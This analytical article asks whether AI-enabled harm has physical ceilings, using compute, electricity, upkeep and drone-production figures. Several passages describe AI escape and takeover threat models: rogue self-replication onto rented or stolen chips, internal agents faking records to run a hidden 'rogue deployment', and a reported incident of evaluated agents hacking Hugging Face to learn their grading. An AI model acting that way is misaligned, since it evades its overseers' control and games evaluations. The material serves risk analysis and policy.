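# Physical and logistical ceilings on the scale of AI-enabled harm

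## What it means for harm to have a ceiling

The ceiling on AI-enabled harm is the largest loss that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person using one, could cause, whatever the attacker's skill or intent. It is a limit on how bad a disaster could get once it happens, which risk analysts call severity and measure in deaths, money or loss of control. Much of the work on AI risk is instead about how likely a disaster is.

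Some hazards have a maximum. A burst dam, for example, cannot release more water than its reservoir holds. Researchers disagree about whether AI-enabled harm has a similar limit. To do damage on a large scale, AI needs electricity and chips, as well as machines, materials, laboratory work or people who will act on its instructions. All of these are scarce, and some researchers conclude that this limits the damage. Others expect capable systems to find ways around the shortages, or point to hazards such as pandemics, which can start small and cause vast harm.

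The dispute covers harm from misuse, in which a person causes harm on purpose with the help of an AI system, and from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Much of the analysis applies to both, because a shortage of machines constrains a terrorist and a misaligned system alike.

A ceiling on harm is useful because it holds even when nobody can estimate the odds. If a warehouse and its stock are worth $40 million, an insurer knows that a fire can cost the owner at most $40 million in property, without knowing how likely a fire is. Probabilities for AI disasters rest on very little data, so a ceiling that didn't depend on them would help anyone who has to regulate or insure the technology.

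### Ceilings, bottlenecks and rate limits

A stolen bank card shows three kinds of protection that are easy to confuse. The PIN is a bottleneck, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not limit the loss if it does. The daily withdrawal allowance is a rate limit, which constrains how fast harm can grow. If the allowance is $500, an owner who cancels the card after two days loses $1,000, and the losses continue for as long as nobody checks the account. The balance is a ceiling on the total loss. If the account holds $5,000 and the bank allows no overdraft, even a skilled and patient thief can take no more than $5,000.

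A formula from risk modelling shows where each protection acts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common danger thresholds for AI companies, and for each route of attack they calculate the expected yearly harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that one success does. P is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through every stage in turn. Take an attack with five stages and an even chance at each: about 3% of attempts succeed. An AI system that raises the odds at one stage to 90% lifts the total to a little under 6%. It has widened a bottleneck, and h has not moved.

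A ceiling is a maximum for h, the harm per success. In their central calculations for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attempts and, on some routes, the chance of success, but they hold h fixed. They use a more general version, in which h can also change, for sensitivity checks. The question of ceilings is whether AI can raise h, and how far, and evidence that AI makes attacks easier or more frequent does not answer it. A ceiling on the harm from each event also does not limit the total for the year. A thousand thefts of $5,000 come to $5 million, so a tool that multiplies attempts can do great damage without producing a large single loss.

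Rate limits need one more quantity, the time T that passes before someone responds. If harm can grow by at most r per day and the stock at risk is S, then

loss ≤ the smaller of S and r × T.

For the bank card, the bound is r × T for the first ten days and the balance after that. When the stock is very large, as the human population is, the bound depends almost entirely on T. A rate limit therefore doesn't cap the total harm on its own. It slows the harm, which helps only if people notice it and can stop it.

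### Where ceilings come from

The firmest ceilings come from physical law. No process can release more energy than its fuel contains, and no signal can travel faster than light. These limits are usually too high to be reassuring in practice. For example, the sunlight that reaches the Earth limits what solar-powered machines could do here, but that limit is easily high enough to allow the destruction of everything people care about.

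A finite stock gives a lower and more useful ceiling, such as the money in an account, the chips in the world's data centres, or the amount of some material that exists outside guarded stores. People can add to the stock, so the ceiling applies only as of a particular date.

A third kind of ceiling is the attacker's throughput multiplied by the defender's response time. If a factory makes 100 armed drones a day and an enemy needs 30 days to find it and shut it down, the factory can contribute at most 3,000 drones to an attack. If AI doubles the output while better surveillance halves the delay, the ceiling stays at 3,000. This ceiling depends on the defender as much as on the attacker, and it doesn't exist if the defender never acts.

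The last source of a ceiling is human consent. Many large harms require many people to go along with them. A coup requires soldiers, and a bank fraud requires clerks who approve the payments. If enough of them refuse, the harm is limited to what the willing can do by themselves. Consent differs from a stock of material because an attacker can buy it or obtain it by deceit, and because machines may come to do the work that once required it.

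Every source except physical law is open to erosion, the rise or disappearance of a ceiling as technology, supply or behaviour changes.

### The precedent of maximum rainfall

For more than 75 years, dam engineers have used a calculated ceiling on rainfall called probable maximum precipitation, the greatest depth of rain held to be physically possible over a given area in a given time. It guides the design of the more than 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear power plants in the United States. To estimate it, specialists take the worst storms on record, judge where else each could have struck, and scale up the rain to match the moistest air that could reach the site. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (National Academies, 2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound, and noted that real storms have exceeded the calculated maxima.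 The data are also sparse. For much of the eastern United States, the figure depends strongly on one storm in July 1942 at Smethport, Pennsylvania, where an observer measured 780 millimetres in four and a half hours with a mason jar.

The committee recommended that agencies drop the absolute limit and define the maximum as a depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded", for a stated period of climate. It put the yearly chance of exceeding present estimates at roughly between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 at each of the country's high-hazard dams would mean about two catastrophic failures a year. The National Academies describe the old figure as a successful engineering standard, but a calculated maximum is still an estimate. It depends on which events were recorded, on assumptions about what could make them worse, and on conditions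 that can change. A ceiling on AI-enabled harm should likewise come with a date and some chance that it is wrong. A risk model that caps or truncates its losses at the ceiling leaves out that chance.

### Yardsticks of harm

Whether a ceiling is reassuring depends on how much harm it permits. Recent US state laws set a low threshold for catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, but the paper's baseline estimate for cybercrime worldwide, about $500 billion a year, adds up many incidents and includes spending on defence, so cybercrime can reach that total without any one attack crossing the legal threshold.

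From here on, a global catastrophe means an event that kills, within five years, at least 10% of the people alive, or about 800 million people today. Some other definitions set a lower threshold and would include an event that killed 100 million people, so two writers can agree on every fact about a hazard and still disagree about whether it "could be globally catastrophic". Extinction, the outcome that a RAND study examined for AI, means the death of every human being.

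These thresholds are far apart. A hazard with a firm ceiling of 100,000 deaths could exceed the statutory threshold of 50 by a factor of 2,000 and still fall short of a global catastrophe by a factor of 8,000. Evidence that an attack could pass the statutory threshold is therefore almost no evidence that it could threaten civilisation, though legislators have no reason to ignore an attack just because it could not.

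Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It might begin without any deaths, so a death toll cannot measure it. It affects ceilings through the response time T. If a bound depends on people intervening, it disappears when they can no longer intervene, even if no machine runs faster than before.

### The argument for bounded harm

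The case that AI-enabled harm has a ceiling well short of global catastrophe is seldom written out in full. It needs three premises:

1. Every route to mass harm needs some physical input or human help.
2. Harm rises no faster than the supply of that input.
3. AI cannot enlarge the supply before defenders respond.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows. Let X be the amount of the input that an attacker controls, and k the most damage that one unit of it can do. Premise 2 implies that the loss is at most k × X. Premise 3 implies that X stays below some limit until defenders act, so the ceiling is k times that limit. The ceiling is less reassuring if much of the input is available at the start. Armed drones fit the pattern well because each carries one charge, so ten times the damage takes about ten times as many drones, and factories need time to build them.

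To support a general claim about AI, though, the argument has to hold for every route to harm. The overall ceiling on AI-enabled harm is the highest ceiling on any single route, so if even one route has no ceiling, there is no overall ceiling. The premises may hold for drones, fraud and most sabotage, and the general conclusion may still be false.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Support for premise 1 comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the benefits of AI by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei considers the effects of "powerful AI", by which he means a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days. An air force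 needs planes as well as pilots, and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Intelligence also needs complementary inputs, and these determine how much gets done when intelligence is plentiful.

Amodei lists five limits on what powerful AI can do. The outside world limits its speed, because cells grow and animals age at a fixed pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many theories but few accelerators. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Human constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules and habits, slow changes that would work technically. Physical laws fix the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

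These five factors limit harm to very different degrees. Physical laws set a true ceiling, but a remote one. The speed of the outside world limits how fast harm can happen. Missing data and chaos are bottlenecks because they make a plan more likely to fail, but a destructive plan may need less foresight than a cancer cure, which has to work reliably without injuring patients. Human constraints mostly stop applying, except that other people can still refuse to help. Amodei's discussion of these constraints assumes an AI that would not want to break laws or hurt people, and he adds that an unaligned AI would return the discussion to risks. The assumption also fails under misuse, because the person giving the orders has already decided to do harm.

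Amodei also expects most of the constraints to loosen. He writes that they bind hard at first, but that "over time intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors", with physical laws as the exception. His example is new laboratory methods that remove the need for live animals. This is a serious concession for premise 3, because the supply is then no longer fixed, and the outcome depends on whether defenders respond before the constraint loosens. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way at all to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. The objection is weak against Amodei's claim, which is about pace, but strong against the claim that harm has a ceiling, because a single workaround is enough to defeat that claim.

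Amodei does not treat the list as a guarantee of safety. He expects the physical world to slow the benefits of powerful AI, but he also fears the same system. In his later essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word and says that AI at this level raises "civilizational concerns" for him.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have given premise 3 its most developed defence. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that will be transformative but over decades. They find limits on speed at three stages: inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Electricity took nearly forty years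 after Thomas Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a road can injure people.

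Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capability will probably keep rising without limit, and propose to stop it from turning into power. They therefore want most defences to be outside the AI model, at the points where an attacker has to act in the world. Examples include email filters against fraudulent messages and screening of the purchases that a biological attacker would have to make. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero, much as further observation can rule out an asteroid impact. They leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large gap in a general claim about ceilings, because armed forces hold most of the destructive capacity that already exists.

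Kapoor and Narayanan later narrow this claim in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They point out that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. AI may therefore change the economy slowly, as electrification did, and still be open to misuse next month. To limit misuse, they rely on the balance between attackers and defenders and on investment in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They grant that the spread of AI has no physical chokepoint comparable to enriched uranium, and that adversaries can match the leading systems within months. But they maintain that a biological attack still depends on materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to write down. They therefore keep premise 1 for biology but do not expect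 scarcity to confine AI itself.

Narayanan has continued to defend the broader picture. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he says there are many bottlenecks between rising capability and its effects, "both good and bad". But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

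The events of summer 2026 tested the idea that defenders respond in time. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investment and policy. Amodei had called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which they trace to the worry that safety work is falling behind. On either account, premise 3 now depends on companies and governments taking steps that a leading company had not taken in this case.

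*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the framework more fundamentally. It argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits govern its progress. Slow progress gives defenders more time to prepare, but the speed of progress does not show whether the total harm has a maximum.

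### Three ways for harm to outrun its inputs

Amodei's factors and Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits concern whether attackers need scarce inputs and how quickly the supply of those inputs can grow. Neither gives a reason to believe premise 2, that harm rises no faster than the supply. Without that premise, a limit on inputs does not imply a limit on the loss. The premise can fail because of shared dependence, self-copying or existing stocks.

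Shared dependence means that many people or machines rely on the same component, so one fault reaches all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and could cause a catastrophic loss of data by misbehaving. They accept that this is possible and blame the concentration of power that would allow it. Causing the fault may take the same effort whether the component serves a thousand customers or a billion, in which case k, the damage per unit of input, grows with the number of customers.

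Some hazards, such as pathogens and computer worms, copy themselves after release. Ten doublings multiply the original quantity by about a thousand, and thirty multiply it by about a billion, so the amount the attacker produced is a very poor guide to the final toll. The toll depends mainly on how fast the copies spread, how many hosts they can reach, and when something stops them.

An existing stock is destructive capacity that is already in place and only has to be triggered. Nuclear arsenals are the clearest example. Governments gathered the uranium, built the missiles and trained the crews decades ago, so an attacker doesn't have to. The attacker may need only a false warning or a forged order, and triggering a larger arsenal doesn't require more of either.

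## Compute and energy: how many AI systems can run at once

Premise 1 fits compute, the processing capacity of the chips that run AI systems, better than any other input, because no AI system can do anything without compute. The supply of chips limits how much thinking AI can do in a day. Deriving a maximum on damage also requires a limit on how much damage a given amount of thinking can do.

Available compute limits how many victims some crimes can reach. Suppose a fraudster runs 10,000 copies of an AI system that phones people and talks them out of their savings. If each call lasts 20 minutes, the copies can make at most 720,000 calls a day, and reaching twice as many victims takes about twice as many chips. A shortage of compute can slow the sabotage of a shared component, but it doesn't cap the number of victims, because the computation required doesn't grow with that number.

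### How to count running copies

Language models read and write text as tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. The number of copies, or instances, that a set of chips can run at once is

instances = available operations per second × utilisation ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second)

An operation is a single multiplication or addition, and utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes to useful work. The first two terms give the arithmetic the chips deliver each second, and the bracket gives the arithmetic one copy uses. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and it needs roughly two operations per token for each one it uses.

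About half a million Nvidia H100 chips, for example, have a combined rating of 10^21 operations per second in low-precision arithmetic. At 30% utilisation they deliver 3 × 10^20. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a copy that writes 50 tokens per second needs 10^13 operations per second. The chips could therefore run 30 million copies at once.

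This estimate is probably too high for demanding work, because the formula leaves out memory. To write each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters and the stored data on everything that copy of the model has read so far. Hundreds of copies on the same machine can share one fetch of the parameters, but each copy has its own stored data, which grows with its context, the text it is working from. The arithmetic per token also grows with context, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

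*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how input length affects the number of AI instances that can run at once. It considers Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second, enough for 400 million instances at 50 tokens per second each. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million tokens per second, enough for 10 million instances. Some of this drop comes from processing the longer input before output begins, and an agent that reuses that processing from one step to the next could avoid part of it. Still, the lower figure is the better guide, because planning and carrying out a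 long project, harmful or not, takes a long context.

Running copies also don't correspond one-to-one with human workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The calculation starts from an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours a day, that is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's output matches that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's processing speed gives only about 100,000 workers.

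The highest and lowest of these results for the same company's chips differ by a factor of 800. So researchers can count chips fairly well and still have little idea how much human work the chips could replace. Epoch AI's figure also covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have staffed 7 million jobs.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

The best-known argument that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks what systems with no more than human ability could do if there were enough of them and they all turned against people. He assumes that such a system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16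 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this figure as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could find ways to use them more efficiently. He concludes that a population of this size, with human-like skills and hostile aims, would threaten civilisation.

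Performing 10^30 operations in a year would take about 270 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year. If that continues, capacity would grow 270-fold in four to five years. Funding may slow this growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

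*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, compares other forecasts of how many human-level systems could run soon after the first one exists. They range from 100,000 to 3 trillion, and the highest assumes rapid improvement in software. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute.

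Karnofsky's count depends on training a model taking far more computation than running it, and later work gives reasons to doubt this. Developers now get part of a model's ability by letting it reason for longer on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first human-level systems might cost more to run than people cost to employ, and copies that run at a loss would not earn the money to run more. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025) predicts that leading models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed. That increase would cut Karnofsky's figure to about 300,000 copies.

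This reduction may be temporary, however. Forethought also describes how developers can train a new model to quickly produce the answers that an older model reached by long reasoning, which lowers the compute each copy needs again. Even the reduced figure of 300,000 expert workers would be far more than any terrorist group has ever had, so this limit isn't reassuring.

Adding copies may also achieve less than adding people. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce little more than one. Copies of a single model may duplicate each other's work even more than human teams do. This matters much more for an AI that has to invent new weapons or outproduce an economy than for an attacker who needs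 a single idea to work.

Coordination is also difficult. Systems owned by rival companies may have different aims and little reason to trust each other, and a technique that let them verify each other's intentions would probably also help their human overseers. Karnofsky assumes coordination for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to other essays.

### Compute outside the developer's control

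These counts describe what a developer could run on its own hardware. In rogue replication, an AI system copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control and then rents or steals more of them. Such a system would start with far less hardware. If it rented 1,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay about $17.5 million a year and, on the assumptions of the earlier example, could run 60,000 copies, or 1,500 if long contexts reduced the number forty-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Renting that many at the same price would cost about $30 billion a year. The rogue system would also be bidding against ordinary customers, whose demand for tokens is growing faster than the supply, according to Epoch AI.

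People disagree about how quickly a rogue system could outgrow this beginning. *Counting AGIs* bases its estimate on the compute used in a single training run, partly because rival companies and governments would not share their chips. A commenter objects that the estimate should count most of the world's compute. They argue that a leaked model would soon be running everywhere, and that a company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid other customers for chips because it would earn more from each one. Another commenter replies that existing contracts and slow purchasing decisions would keep the first round of buying small. That is plausible, but these obstacles would only slow the buying and would not cap the total.

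More powerful rogue systems are also harder to hide. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that its two smaller test models could copy themselves and were small enough to run on consumer graphics cards. It warns that containment becomes much harder once self-replication reaches such hardware. The strongest models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K2.6's parameters alone take up about 500 gigabytes, so a system of that size needs specialised servers, which are fewer and easier to trace. For now, a rogue system can't easily be both widespread and powerful, but this constraint is eroding because small models keep catching up with the large models of a year or two before.

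Specialised chips can also escape official control in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. This is far more than the 1,000 chips in the example, but humans did the smuggling, so it is not evidence that an AI could do the same. Karnofsky imagines an AI using human allies to rent servers and property for an "AI headquarters" that the authorities would take for an ordinary business.

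Karnofsky also suggests that copies of an AI might not need to leave a company's servers, since they could fake the evidence of what they were doing there. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

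Agents running inside a developer are limited by the share of its chips they can use without anyone noticing, not by the price of renting chips. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 chips, enough to run a million copies under the example's assumptions. A company's records of what its own chips are doing matter more in this scenario than the world's supply of chips.

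### Electricity

Power supply gives a second way to calculate how many copies can run. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to OpenAI figures reported by Epoch AI. The 2025 figure would supply about 1.5 million American homes. It equals 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so one gigawatt supports about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 55 million copies in the example. This ceiling rises even without new power stations, because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's electricity use roughly tripled each year, while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled.

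Large power stations take years to plan and build, so electricity limits how fast AI fleets can grow. This limits training most, because training works best inside a single data centre. Forethought notes that the largest sites have begun to need their own power plants. *Counting AGIs* extended a forecasting model from Epoch AI to 2040 and found that power would become the main limit on the largest training runs in 2030. Finished models are easier to run across many sites, wherever there is spare capacity. A shortage of electricity may therefore delay the next generation of models but do little to restrict the use of existing ones.

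Defenders can also use electricity demand to find and stop large fleets. A site that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, and its supplier can disconnect it. But the 1,000 rented chips in the earlier example draw only about 1.1 megawatts, as much as 900 homes, and that load would not look suspicious in a commercial data centre.

### Dependence on upkeep

Data centres also need technicians to replace failed parts, grid operators to balance supply and demand, and factory workers to make the next generation of chips. An AI that wrecked the economy would lose their work, which suggests that the damage AI can do is also capped at what the economy sustaining it can survive.

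The chips would last for some time. If 10% of them failed each year and nobody replaced any, 35% would still work after ten years and 4% after thirty. A fleet that began with 30 million copies would still run more than a million after thirty years. The power supply would probably fail much sooner, because most grids need fuel, repairs and constant supervision. To outlast the human economy, an AI would need a protected source of electricity and machines that could maintain it and eventually build more machines. It could salvage parts for years, so it wouldn't need to replace the whole world economy at once. But it would need many more capable robots than exist today, so this protection weakens as robot production grows.

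Whether the need for upkeep limits the harm depends on what the attacker wants. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to keep the economy working until machines can replace people. This deterrent fails if the AI overestimates how well it could manage alone. Even if the deterrent holds, the AI could do a great deal of harm without causing a collapse, for example by taking control and keeping the engineers at their jobs. The AI's dependence on people also does not rule out a global catastrophe as defined here, since the death of 10% of humanity might leave enough people to run the power stations and chip factories.

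An AI that doesn't care about its own survival has no reason to hold back. It might expect to achieve its goal, such as a high score on a test, within days and have no use for chips after that. The collapse would eventually shut it down, so the loss is at most the rate of harm multiplied by the time until the power fails. But if the attack takes a week and the backup generators have fuel for two weeks, the AI can finish before the power fails. The limit also doesn't apply to a self-copying hazard such as a pathogen, which keeps spreading after the computers have stopped.

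A person who misuses AI to carry out an attack needs it only until the attack is under way. Criminals who want to spend what they steal and rulers who want to stay in power both depend on a working economy, so they have a reason not to destroy it. A group that wants mass death and accepts its own destruction has no such reason, and it would lose nothing if the chips later failed.

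## Machines, materials and supply chains

A group that doesn't care whether the chips keep running still needs something to kill people with. If its weapons kill a few people at a time, every extra victim costs more ammunition, and premise 2, that harm rises no faster than the supply of some input, holds well. The toll is

casualties = units × share that get through × casualties per unit

Factories and stockpiles determine the number of units, and defences determine the share that get through. The casualties per unit depend on the size of the charge and how closely people are gathered.

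### How many drones a global catastrophe would take

Suppose an attacker uses small armed drones with one charge each, half of them get through, and each of those kills one person. The attacker would then need 1.6 billion drones to kill 800 million people, the threshold for a global catastrophe.

Ukraine builds more military drones than any other country. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), Ukrainian factories made 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and the government plans 7 million for 2026. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link and flies into the target. At 7 million a year, Ukraine would need almost 230 years to build 1.6 billion drones.

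Other figures for 2026 vary, partly because officials often quote capacity or plans instead of output. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine could be on track for 5 or 6 million aerial and naval drones, while President Volodymyr Zelensky claims 10 million drones a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*. Even at Zelensky's rate, the attacker would need 160 years. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones. Armies use drones up quickly, so the stock on hand is much smaller than a year's output. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) estimates that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500.

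Battlefield results suggest that an attacker would need more drones than the example assumes. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine’s Drone Economy* cites Ukrainian defence ministry data showing 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, which put nearly 240,000 Russian personnel out of action. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) reports that the army expected to receive 3 million FPV drones that year. Together, these figures give about 12 drones per casualty, compared with two in the example. At that rate, a global catastrophe would take about 10 billion drones.

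These counts come from a government at war and leave out hits that nobody filmed. They also describe soldiers, who dig in, spread out and jam radio links. People in a crowded city would be much easier to hit. A ceiling has to be based on the most a drone could do, not the average. If every drone got through and killed ten people, 80 million drones would be enough, which is eight years of output at the rate Zelensky claims.

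### The case that drone swarms were too small

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, applied similar reasoning to lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. They concluded that production limits and cost made swarms of these weapons unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk in the near term. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions of the world, far below the 800 million used here.

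As evidence on production, Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy just over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Consumer drone sales were larger, at about 5 million in 2020. Maas and colleagues accepted that an attack on the scale of their threshold could become feasible if all commercial supply chains switched to making weapons.

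In 2023 alone, Ukraine made almost ten times as many drones as Janes had expected the whole world to buy for military use in a decade. If half of all drones reach their targets and each of those kills one person, a million deaths would take 2 million drones, and Ukraine built more than that in 2024. Production limits therefore no longer support the conclusion at the threshold of a million deaths that Maas and colleagues chose. They still support it at the global catastrophe threshold of 800 million deaths. At the same rate, seven million drones would kill 3.5 million people, less than 0.5% of that threshold.

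Maas and colleagues foresaw that determined states might buy far more drones, and mentioned that the US Navy was already discussing swarms of up to a million. Sales figures and Ukraine's present output are weak guides to what industry could make, because both reflect what armies have chosen to buy. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, spread over more than 160 companies. Zelensky, quoted in Militarnyi's *Zelensky*, said about 45% of drone-making capacity was in use and blamed a lack of money. Output rose quickly when money arrived. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that deliveries to the defense ministry's procurement agency reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025.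 The agency is only one buyer, so total production may have grown less.

Cost is a weaker barrier than production. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that a small anti-personnel drone could cost $100. If delivery doubles the price and half the drones succeed, an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, or $400 per casualty. At that price, a global catastrophe would cost $320 billion. Real drones are more expensive. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, gives prices of several hundred dollars for some models in the Ukraine war and several thousand for a planned US Army purchase. At $500 per drone and another $500 for delivery, a global catastrophe would cost $1.6 trillion.

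No terrorist group could pay that, but a large state could over several years. The AI industry alone now spends nearly $1 trillion a year on data centres and equipment. The state would have little reason to do so, however, since Maas and colleagues found swarms somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They expected armed forces to use swarms to supplement their nuclear deterrents.

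Changing the size of the drones doesn't remove the limit either. Maas and colleagues doubt that the insect-sized machines some writers imagine, in clouds of billions, could carry enough power or payload to do much more than reconnaissance. Larger drones could each carry more explosive, but explosives would then be the scarce input. The attacker would also have to move the drones within range of people on every continent, and Maas and colleagues think a non-state group would find it hard to prepare even a much smaller attack undetected.

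### What AI can supply and what it cannot

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous weapons, distinguishes weapons limited mainly by technical expertise from those limited mainly by materials. AI can supply expertise, so it directly lowers the barrier to the first kind. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of the second kind, because a builder with free expert advice would still have to pay for uranium enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. The essay treats cyberweapons as limited almost entirely by expertise. It puts biological weapons in the same group, but Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that materials and equipment remain a serious obstacle to making them.

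Drones need both, and the proportional model shows how much each one matters. An FPV drone normally needs its own pilot, and jamming can cut the pilot's link. Software that steers the drone removes both problems and so raises the share that get through, though never above 100%. In the original example, perfect guidance cuts the requirement from 1.6 billion drones to 800 million. Better choice of targets could raise the casualties per drone, up to the limit of what the charge can do. Beyond those limits, more deaths require more drones, so Amodei's point about pilots and planes applies almost literally.

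The model does not apply if the drones only have to start the harm, for example by spreading a pathogen or disabling infrastructure that millions of people depend on.

Making more drones requires more motors, which need permanent magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China dominates the production of these magnets and supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts, according to Tollast. It used this position in December 2024 to hold back batteries from the American drone maker Skydio, and it has since restricted Ukraine's access to magnets. Some parts from other countries cost up to ten times as much.

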